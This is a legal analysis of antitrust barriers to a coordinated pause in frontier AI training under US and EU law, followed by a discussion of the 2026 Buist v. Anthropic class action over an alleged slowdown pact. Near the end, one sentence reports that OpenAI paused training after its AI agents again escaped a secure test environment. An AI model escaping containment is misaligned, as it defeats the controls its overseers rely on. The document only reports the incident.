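Section 708 approval is worth seeking only if developers could not lawfully halt training together without it, which depends on how they arrange the halt. The most detailed design for a halt is in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Alaga and Schuett wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers stop only when a test reveals a specific danger, whereas an open letter earlier that year had asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months.

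### Coordinated pausing

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research.
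3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 causes most of the legal trouble, because a developer may have to stop even though its own model has not failed any test. Alaga and Schuett also left the thresholds and the definition of "similar" models to later research. If a real agreement were that vague, rivals would have to decide case by case how much to compete.

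The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who tests | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Developers publish results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside tester | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
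| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought that the shared auditor was the best compromise between what would work and what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require developers to pause. They warned that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead (2025) later examined each version under section 1 of the Sherman Act in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

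### Pausing without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements between independent companies. A developer that decides by itself to stop training does not violate it, so voluntary pausing is the safest of the three private versions.

Developers that stop training at about the same time have not necessarily agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because it described only parallel behavior, which each company could have chosen for its own reasons. Suppose one AI developer publishes the results of a failed test and stops training. A second developer reads the results, finds the same problem in its own model and stops too. The second developer has reacted to information about a danger without making an agreement with the first.

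A pause that makes sense only if everyone joins is harder to defend. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel behavior plus further evidence, such as contacts between the companies or conduct that would be against each company's interest if it acted alone. An AI pause could easily involve both. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a single developer's pause would accomplish little, and Anthropic has written that stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead. If several developers then stopped at the same time, a plaintiff could quote that statement to argue that each would have been giving up its position for nothing if it had acted alone.

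Each developer would need a reason to pause on its own, such as fear that thieves would steal a dangerous model or that the company would be liable for the damage. Parallel pauses are therefore a good option when a test reveals a danger that would make a careful company stop anyway, but they work poorly for a general slowdown, which developers want to make together because any one that slowed down alone would fall too far behind.

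Anthropic has publicly written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement alone is not an agreement, but if two rivals replied with matching promises and all three then stopped, a jury might well find an offer and two acceptances. The FTC can also act under its own statute against an invitation to collude, even if nobody accepts it.

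### Contracts and shared auditors

A pausing agreement leaves no doubt on this point. In Alaga and Schuett's version, the developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, notify each other of failures and stop work until they meet the safety thresholds. A developer that breaks the contract pays a penalty, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes.

Felstead argues that the features that would make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement. Developers will not stop unless they know what triggers the pause, what ends it and whether their rivals have really stopped, so they need written terms, inspections and penalties for cheating. In court, the written terms would show what they had agreed to, and the inspection reports would show that each company had checked that its rivals were holding back. Penalties are especially awkward because the contract would punish a company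 for developing its product. Alaga and Schuett point out that the penalty would have to be very large, because a developer might otherwise pay it and keep training.

Felstead is right that a workable pause would be easy to prove, but proving an agreement does not prove that it is unreasonable, since lawful joint ventures have detailed contracts too. If a court applied the rule of reason, precise triggers and good verification might even help the developers show that they had stopped only the dangerous work, and only for as long as necessary. The dilemma is most serious if the court applies the per se rule, because it would then not consider how carefully the developers had designed the pause.

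Alaga and Schuett hoped to avoid the problem by having each developer sign with a third party instead. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to pause. This probably would not help, because courts treat a rule that competitors adopt through their own association as an agreement among them.

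An independent auditor would be better, but the developers might still have an agreement with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked for the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy among the distributors without direct evidence that they had talked to one another, because each had gone along knowing that the plan involved the others. Under the shared-auditor version, each developer promises to stop when another developer's model fails, so one company's failed test would, as Felstead puts it, suppress another company's output. A company would be unlikely to promise that unless its rivals had promised it too.

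Developers could reduce this risk if each promised the auditor only that it would stop work on its own model if that model failed. The auditor could publish each failure, and the other developers could decide separately whether to retest. This arrangement would be easier to defend, but it would give up the promise to stop together, which distinguishes coordinated pausing from ordinary safety testing.

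### Would the per se rule apply?

Once there is an agreement, the most important question is whether a court will consider the reasons for it. The leading case on output limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). In 1981, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, adopted a football television plan that limited the total number of televised games and how often any one college could appear. Its stated aim was to protect stadium attendance. Several colleges with strong teams negotiated their own contract with NBC, the NCAA threatened to punish colleges that took part, and the dispute ended in court, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *The Case of the Rogue Football TV Contract* (2013).

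The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits under the per se rule because such limits are so likely to harm competition. But it applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on football broadcasts, because colleges cannot offer football unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because limiting broadcasts was not necessary for having a football season, and protecting ticket sales from televised games meant protecting one product from competition with another.

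Felstead suggests that developers with an independent auditor and objective tests could argue, by analogy with the NCAA, that their product also requires cooperation. The analogy is weak, because AI developers already make and sell models without agreeing on when to stop. They would have to argue that no developer can offer *safe* advanced AI alone, since any company that stops to fix a danger will lose to one that doesn't. This may be true, but it is a claim that competition makes the product dangerous, which the Supreme Court rejected as a defense six years before the NCAA case.

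Another argument is that courts should not apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement. Felstead cites the NCAA case for this as well, but the Court said there that its decision did not rest on a lack of experience with the arrangement. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) is better support, because the Court declined to treat a new kind of collective music license as simple price fixing. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors had agreed on maximum fees, the Court held that the per se rule did not need a new justification for each industry. Developers would therefore have to show that a pause triggered by a failed test is a new kind of agreement, because the novelty of AI would not be enough.

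### Is stopping research an output restriction?

The developers could also deny that a training halt restricts output in the relevant sense. In a footnote to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, O'Keefe (2021) suggests that courts worry about output limits because producers use them to raise prices. Companies that refuse to make a dangerous product at all are not keeping its supply at a profitable level.

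This argument is somewhat persuasive for a halt that affects only training. Suppose three developers start no new training runs for six months but keep selling their existing models to everyone who wants them. Customers can buy as much as before. A training run is a step toward a product, and it may fail.

But customers also pay for improvement. If all the leading models stop getting better at once, their sellers have less reason to cut prices and also save the cost of training. Felstead counts an agreement to limit development as an output restriction. The government challenged such an agreement in 1969, when the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to avoid competing in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so the case did not establish whether the per se rule applies to research. But it shows that a company can't assume an agreement is safe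 from challenge because the product is still in development.

The argument is weakest for the full coordinated pausing scheme, in which developers also withhold finished models and restrict access to models already in use. Restricting access plainly reduces current supply. O'Keefe accepts that courts usually treat a joint refusal to produce something as illegal per se, and he relies on a special doctrine for professionals to avoid that result. Developers would therefore have a stronger argument if they limited their agreement to training. Even then, a lawyer could tell them only that the per se rule might not apply.

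### Why safety is a doubtful justification

Escaping the per se rule would not be enough if the court then refused to consider safety. The main obstacle to a safety defense is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, so a client could discuss the fee only after choosing an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid low and then do inferior work, which would endanger the public.

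The trial judge made no findings on whether competition would have these effects, and the Supreme Court agreed that none were necessary. Even under the rule of reason, defendants cannot argue that competition is itself unreasonable. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

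As O'Keefe notes, the usual argument for a training halt closely resembles the engineers' argument. It is that developers are racing, which tempts them to spend too little on safety and leaves the public bearing the risk. Even excellent evidence that the race is dangerous might not help the developers, because the engineers lost without a ruling on whether they were right about the danger.

The Court applied the same principle in 1986 to a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The insurers used the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and the dentists argued that withholding them protected the quality of care. The Court would not let competitors withhold something customers wanted on the ground that the customers would make bad choices with it. Developers who agreed to withhold a better model would face the same objection.

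Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. This distinction is morally serious, but its legal value is uncertain, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew in 1978 that engineers' work affected public safety. O'Keefe reads the later cases as requiring benefits for consumers in the market, so reducing a risk to the general public would not count. On that reading, a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe would be the hardest kind to defend, even though it has the strongest public justification.

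Developers would have a stronger argument if their agreement targeted a defect in a particular model. The Court told the engineers that they could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, and it accepted that ethical rules can sometimes help competition. Suppose a test shows that a new model secretly inserts security holes into its customers' software. Customers can't easily detect this. If developers agree not to sell any model with that defect until they can fix it, customers can compare the remaining models with more confidence. The agreement still limits what each company may sell, but its purpose is to improve competition on quality. Developers would find it much harder to argue that a six-month halt in all advanced training has that purpose.

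### Professional ethics

O'Keefe makes the best argument for putting safety agreements under the rule of reason. He proposes that AI *engineers* agree, through a rule of their professional body, not to build unsafe AI. Courts have sometimes given professions more leeway to regulate themselves than they give ordinary businesses. O'Keefe derives three conditions for this leeway from the cases: a professional body adopts the rule, the rule doesn't directly affect price or the level of output, and its purpose is to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

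He relies especially on *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The Supreme Court held that the association's restrictions on advertisements promising low prices deserved a full examination, because patients have trouble judging dentists' claims and a ban on misleading advertisements might improve competition. AI engineers similarly know much more than their customers about whether a model is safe.

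O'Keefe also cites a medical case, *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association had forbidden doctors to associate professionally with anyone who did not practice on a scientific basis, and applied the ban to chiropractors. A federal appeals court held that the rule of reason governed the dispute because the doctors said they were protecting patients. O'Keefe adds that engineers already accept similar duties. The engineering society's ethics board has advised that a computer engineer may not write software that understates a power plant's pollution, and O'Keefe knows of no antitrust suit against such safety rules.

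O'Keefe claims only that there is a plausible argument for applying the rule of reason. He does not predict that the engineers would win, and they could still lose under that standard, as the medical association did in *Wilk* after a further trial. The appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

O'Keefe's argument also fits a training halt less well than it fits a code of ethics. A halt would be an agreement among companies that sell a product, whereas the engineers he describes would be following a professional rule in which they arguably have no financial interest. A company that is ahead may gain a lot from a halt, and Alaga and Schuett worried that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors. A rule against building *unsafe* AI also leaves engineers free to build safe AI, while a general halt stops both. The argument might protect an engineer who refused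 to work on a model that had failed a serious test, and perhaps a professional rule requiring that refusal, but it does little to protect three companies that agree to stop all training above a certain size.

### Safety standards

Companies outside the professions can also agree on safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, but that most lower courts had still applied the rule of reason. The Court said safety standards could have considerable benefits if experts set them on objective grounds and the procedure kept out people with an interest in stifling competition.

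The procedure in that case was unfair because makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited new members to a standards association and paid for them to attend its meeting to vote against allowing plastic pipes. The Court held that the antitrust laws applied to their conduct. An AI standard would be at similar risk if the leading developers wrote tests that their own models could pass and a newcomer's could not. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, therefore recommends transparent procedures and due process.

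This is probably the strongest reply to the per se argument, and developers could redesign a pause around it. An independent body could publish a test for a dangerous capability, and developers could agree that if a model failed, they would stop training it until they had added suitable safeguards. A developer whose model passed could continue training it. The agreement would then resemble a fire-safety standard for furniture, which blocks the sale only of products that fail it.

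The comparison fails when an agreement requires every company to stop because of one company's failure. A furniture maker doesn't close its factory because a rival's sofa caught fire. Developers could answer that similar training methods produce similar dangers, so a failure in one model is evidence about the others. But they could then test the other models, and a court would ask why testing was not enough. Their best answer would be that training itself might be dangerous before anyone could test the model. That might justify a short pause while the developers investigated, but not an open-ended one.

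### Joint research law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because fear of antitrust suits was discouraging companies from doing research together. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying contract to carry out a joint venture. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit a plaintiff to actual rather than treble damages, and may recover their legal fees if they win.

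The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably cover developers who wrote a dangerous-capability test together or shared methods for making models more reliable. It is a poor fit for an agreement to halt training. A protected venture may not include an agreement that restricts the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a participant's products. Read narrowly, this excludes agreements to delay a release but not agreements to delay training. But the Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict a participant's other research, unless they are needed to protect the venture's confidential information. Developers therefore could not protect a promise to stop their own training by attaching it to a small joint safety project.

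Felstead also suggests that a shared auditor might count as a standards organization, a category Congress added to the Act in 2004. This would help the auditor more than the developers, because the Act's definition of a standards organization excludes the companies that take part in it.

Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow a pause that responds to an identified risk through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Such a pause would no longer be automatically illegal, and the damages could be lower. But the Act only moves an agreement from the per se rule to the rule of reason, under which the engineers lost in 1978. Congress would also have to tell courts to count the prevention of harm to the public as a benefit, because otherwise they might be unable to consider the developers' main reason for pausing.

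### When the law requires the halt

A statute requiring developers to stop training would remove most of these problems, because companies do not conspire merely by obeying the same law. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a rent-control ordinance amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the limit without any agreement among the landlords. Developers could also lobby together for a statute, because the Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not ban joint efforts to obtain legislation.

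The statute would have to give the regulator the power to order every affected developer to halt. In Alaga and Schuett's version, the law requires a developer to pause when its own model fails, but the regulator only asks the other developers to suspend similar work. Those developers would have less protection from antitrust law. Each could still decide alone to follow the request, but if they met to decide how to respond, they would be making an agreement that no law required, and an official's encouragement did not protect Arnott in 1940.

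Companies could also go beyond what the statute required. If it required a three-month pause and they agreed to six months, the statute would give them no defense for the last three.

A legal duty to pause would require Congress to define a frontier model and a dangerous capability in terms that would not quickly go out of date, and developers might lobby for weak rules. But it is the simplest solution under antitrust law, and the only form of coordinated pause that would not require anyone to prove that the pause was good for competition.

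### European law

Companies with customers in Europe could still be liable under EU law even if American law protected their agreement. Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition within the EU. The European Commission can apply it to American companies if their conduct has sufficient effects there, wherever they made the agreement. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, expected that Article 101 would normally apply to large AI developers, since they sell worldwide and have European subsidiaries. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to end the agreement. Customers and rivals can sue for damages in national courts.

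Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the Commission does not have to prove they had any effect. These include paying a rival to delay a product and agreeing to limit output. Agreements to limit research can also be illegal. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had not fixed prices. An agreement to slow the development of AI would be open to a similar charge. The developers could say that they were making their product safer, whereas the carmakers had held back a technology that reduced pollution.

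EU law is also stricter than American law about parallel announcements. Hua and Belfield examined OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A promise that OpenAI made alone would be lawful. But the Commission has taken the view that public announcements can be a form of coordination if they reduce rivals' uncertainty about each other's plans, as in a 2016 case about container shipping companies that announced future price increases. Hua and Belfield therefore advised developers not to contact competitors to persuade them to make similar promises. A developer that publicly offered to pause if others did would face more legal risk in the EU than in the US.

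In one respect, EU law is more flexible than the American per se rule. Even a serious restriction can in theory qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3). The companies have to prove four things:

- the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable;
- the companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

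Hua and Belfield thought developers would struggle to meet the first condition, because they would need evidence that slowing the race made AI safer, and competition authorities generally assume that rivalry improves quality. The third would be difficult to meet if audits or monitoring could achieve the same result. The fourth creates what they call a "catch-22", because a halt by only some developers may achieve little while the others keep racing, but a halt by all of them eliminates the competition that the law requires them to leave.

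A temporary halt might meet the fourth condition more easily than the case Hua and Belfield wrote about, in which a developer joins forces with a rival. The companies would still compete to sell their existing models, and would compete in training again when the halt ended. This argument would be reasonable for a pause of a few weeks but weak for a halt with no end date.

The EU also exempts some joint research agreements automatically. Hua and Belfield analyzed the 2010 rules, which the EU replaced in 2023. Under those rules, an agreement that limited output generally did not qualify. Competing companies also could not have a combined market share above 25 percent, a limit the leading AI developers might well exceed.

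An American statute modeled on section 252 would not change any of this, because Congress cannot provide a defense under the EU treaty. Developers would also have to deal separately with British law, which has a prohibition very similar to Article 101. The Commission can give companies some reassurance, as it did in April 2020, when it published conditions under which competitors could cooperate during the pandemic. Like the American agreements on masks and nuclear fuel, that cooperation was meant to get more of a scarce product to the people who needed it.

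## Buist v. Anthropic: the lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court under section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Buist v. Anthropic* (case number 3:26-cv-10693), they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the development of their models. The alleged agreement is much less definite than a contract to pause, and the evidence for it is mostly what the companies' leaders had said in public over the previous few months.

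### What the companies said

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an essay, its Anthropic Institute wrote that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought checking would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic planned to organize conversations about these problems in the following months with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies.

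The essay described a possible future deal. Its most useful part for a plaintiff is the plan to talk to other AI companies, since competitors usually have to communicate before they can agree.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the U.S. government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, but none of them promised to slow development. The plaintiffs did not sue Meta, so they apparently don't think an executive's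 signature was enough to make a company part of the alleged pact.

Amodei went further on September 12, in an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. He thought it would help if the government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least" enabled them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026).

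Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

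### What they had agreed

These statements show that the leaders of four competing companies supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, and that three of the companies were in contact. None includes a promise to delay a model, limit the size of training runs or stop on a particular date.

Altman's remark is the hardest to interpret. He said he wanted to begin the work of "providing this confidence", which could mean joint safety tests, a common standard or an agreed limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Antitrust law treats these very differently. Lehane's confirmation shows that the companies were talking, but not what they decided.

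Amodei's request for a waiver also helps the plaintiffs less than it first seems to, because it isn't necessarily an admission that a joint slowdown would be illegal. He asked for a waiver for *conversations*, and a careful lawyer might want one even for talks that ended without any agreement, since a later plaintiff could use the talks as evidence.

### The complaint

The plaintiffs sued in the Northern District of California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of these services.

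The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow how quickly they improve competing products. In the second paragraph of the complaint, they describe this agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their theory, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other leaders accepted it. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun to form months earlier.

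Stan points out that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Every fact in the complaint comes from a press report or a named executive's public statement.

The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money because the products they pay for will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

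They have also conceded that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint.

The plaintiffs also do not claim that the companies are only pretending to worry about safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies were allowed to control safety. The plaintiffs would gain little by disputing the companies' sincerity, because under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on engineers, sincere fears probably could not justify the agreement.

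The plaintiffs emphasize the exchange about the waiver. Amodei had said a waiver was needed. No waiver existed, Congress had passed no exemption, and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down, but Altman said OpenAI would go ahead anyway. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

That is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Companies ask whether a plan is lawful while they are still considering it, as well as after they have adopted it, and many lawful joint projects also worry antitrust lawyers. Altman may have thought that the work OpenAI had in mind did not need an exemption. If courts treated asking about a plan's legality as an admission, companies would avoid asking.

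### Pleading an agreement

The companies will probably move to dismiss first, arguing that the plaintiffs would lose even if all their factual allegations were true. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in this case, upheld the dismissal of a complaint that didn't explain who had done what, with whom, where and when.

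The *Buist* plaintiffs give names and dates but are vague about what the companies allegedly agreed to do. The companies can argue that their leaders merely shared an opinion, without agreeing to act on it.

The case is also unusual because the plaintiffs sued over what they see as an agreement before anyone could have seen much of its effect. Plaintiffs in antitrust conspiracy cases often start with something the competitors did, such as raising prices in the same week, and try to show that an agreement was behind it.

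They can answer that section 1 makes the agreement itself illegal, and that an agreement doesn't need a signature or precise terms. Nobody signed a contract in Arnott's gasoline-buying program. The Ninth Circuit wrote in 1965 that a "knowing wink" can mean more than words.

Companies can also collude in public. When several states accused oil companies of coordinating gasoline prices, the Ninth Circuit held in 1990 that a jury could infer an agreement partly from the companies' public price announcements, which seemed to have little purpose except to help them coordinate. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., let airline passengers pursue a claim that American, Delta, Southwest and United had conspired to limit the seats they offered. The airlines' executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline" in public.

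The airline case is the better comparison because it concerned output rather than price. But the passengers could also cite years of limited capacity to support their reading of what the executives meant. Amodei's essay also had an obvious purpose other than coordinating with rivals, which was to persuade the public and the government.

Lehane's confirmation is therefore the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows that three of the four defendants had been in private contact for weeks when their leaders publicly endorsed the same goal. Competitors can meet without conspiring, and these companies may have discussed only how to test models. Still, private talks on a closely related subject make an agreement noticeably more plausible than matching social media posts would.

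Lehane mentioned only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the public evidence against SpaceXAI is mainly Musk's response to the essay. A judge could reasonably dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI and let the rest of the case continue.

If any part of the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand emails, meeting notes and release schedules. These would show fairly quickly whether the companies discussed the pace of development or only safety tests, which is the main question the public statements leave open.

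### Proving that progress slowed

Private plaintiffs who want damages must show that the alleged pact caused a slowdown, because they can recover only for an injury to their "business or property". They have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. A prosecutor would not have to show that the pact had slowed anything.

That comparison is hard to make for AI because new models arrive at irregular intervals and can take months to train and test. A decision to slow down in September might not affect customers until the following year, so subscribers could hardly have noticed a difference six days after the essay.

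Companies also slow down for their own reasons. In late September, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, Fortune reported. The plaintiffs might cite that pause as part of the pact. But OpenAI could say it would have paused regardless of what its rivals did, and the plaintiffs accept that a company may make that decision on its own. The plaintiffs would have to separate any delay caused by the alleged pact from delays caused by accidents, shortages of computing power and failed experiments.

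The companies' internal plans could make a slowdown much easier to prove. Suppose a schedule from early September has a training run starting in October, and a version from two weeks later moves it to January because "the others are waiting too". The plaintiffs would then have evidence of both the agreement and a three-month delay. Otherwise, their economists would have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without the agreement, and the companies' economists would dispute the estimate.

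The plaintiffs have an easier task with the injunction, because they need only show that the agreement threatens to harm them. A judge could order the four companies not to carry out an agreement about pace, or not to discuss release dates and training plans with each other, but couldn't sensibly order them to invent things faster. An overly broad order could also stop them from warning each other about a dangerous model.

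### Proving harm to subscribers

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), a case brought by a hearing aid buyer, that consumers can sue under the antitrust laws when a conspiracy makes them overpay. The *Buist* plaintiffs' complaint is less familiar because they are not relying on a price increase, and they still get access each month to the models their subscriptions cover. The companies will probably argue that nobody promised subscribers a better model by a certain date, and that those who are disappointed can cancel.

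The plaintiffs have a good reply to the argument that unhappy subscribers can cancel. Subscribers can normally leave a slow company for a faster one, but switching doesn't help if all the main companies have agreed to slow down. Subscribers are also paying for improvement, so they can lose out even if the price stays the same.

The loss would still be hard to estimate. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an economist estimates that without the pact they would have had a better model three months earlier, worth an extra $3 a month to them. The loss is $9, or $27 after trebling. For a class of ten million such subscribers, that comes to $270 million. The economist might base the $3 figure on surveys or on what customers pay for better models. Plaintiffs must prove that they suffered some loss, but courts then allow a reasonable estimate of the amount, because otherwise a company could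 escape liability by causing harm that is hard to measure.

The alleged pact was so recent that the plaintiffs may be unable to prove past damages even if they are right about the agreement. Their case would be stronger if they amended the complaint after a delayed release.

ChatGPT subscribers have sued Microsoft on a more conventional antitrust theory. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI inflated the price of ChatGPT. A California federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, which appears to cover the same case. That case concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing rather than an agreement among rival developers to slow down, so it is not a reliable guide to *Buist*.

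Arbitration could be a problem here too. OpenAI's consumer terms have required most subscribers to take disputes to an arbitrator individually. The ruling against Microsoft would not necessarily stop OpenAI from enforcing those terms, and if OpenAI succeeded, many ChatGPT subscribers would drop out of the class.

### The right to ask for regulation

The companies can also argue that much of what the plaintiffs cite is lobbying. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) protects joint lobbying even by companies that want to weaken a competitor. This protection fits "Pacing the Frontier" well, because the signatories asked the government to act, and it also fits Amodei's request for a waiver. If a jury found an agreement mainly because of those two documents, the companies would have a strong argument on appeal that they were being punished for petitioning the government.

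The plaintiffs' concession about lobbying lets them say that they are suing only over a private agreement to slow down in the meantime. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients had refused to take new cases until the city changed the law to raise their fees, which it did. The Supreme Court held that they could lobby together for higher fees, but that this didn't protect their boycott. Similarly, AI developers can jointly ask Congress to require slower training, but they can't use the right to petition as a defense for slowing down together while they wait.

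Altman's refusal to wait helps the plaintiffs on this point because he was describing work the companies could start without the government. The plaintiffs may still be able to use the lobbying as background, because the Supreme Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps explain other conduct and is not unfairly prejudicial.

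Amodei's September essay is a harder case than the July statement because he addressed his rivals as well as the government. A court could protect his request for a waiver and still treat his appeal to other companies as evidence of an offer. *Noerr* protects the private talks much less, unless the companies can show that they were working out what to ask the government for.

### The companies' response

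None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19, the day after the filing. Altman had said before the suit that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin, which is the closest any of them has come to a public legal position. His statement seems to conflict with Amodei's view that some conversations would need a waiver, but they may have had different conversations in mind. Comparing methods for testing a model carries much less legal risk for two companies than comparing the dates on which they plan to train the next one.

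The case's status in December 2026 is unclear, because the news reports date from its first days and describe neither an answer to the complaint nor a ruling. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the papers, or about 60 if it waives formal delivery. In large cases the parties often agree on more time, so a judge might not rule on a motion to dismiss until 2027.

### What a section 252 defense would have changed

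Suppose Congress had given AI developers the oil companies' defense before June 2026, with the same conditions. The plaintiffs could still have sued.

The defense would not have covered the public exchange of September 12, because Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were not developing a voluntary agreement under official supervision when they published their views. Any agreement they were making lacked the required approval, and they needed no defense if they were only expressing opinions.

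The section 252 defense could have made more difference to the private talks, because it protects companies while they are still drafting an agreement, which is roughly what Amodei wanted a waiver for. He thought the government need not take part, but section 252 would have required a federal employee to call and chair the drafting meetings and the government to keep a record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore could not have held several weeks of informal talks and claimed the defense afterward.

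An official record would also have removed much of the guesswork about what the companies agreed to. If the transcripts showed only discussions of safety tests, the companies might have been able to end the case before trial, but if they showed the companies agreeing to later release dates without an approved plan, the plaintiffs would have had direct evidence of an illegal agreement.

Altman's decision not to wait would have looked worse if a section 252 procedure had been available. OpenAI would then have been closer to the position of Arnott, who in 1935 knew how to apply for approval and chose not to. In 2026 AI companies had no special procedure, though section 708 was a possible route if the President had been willing.

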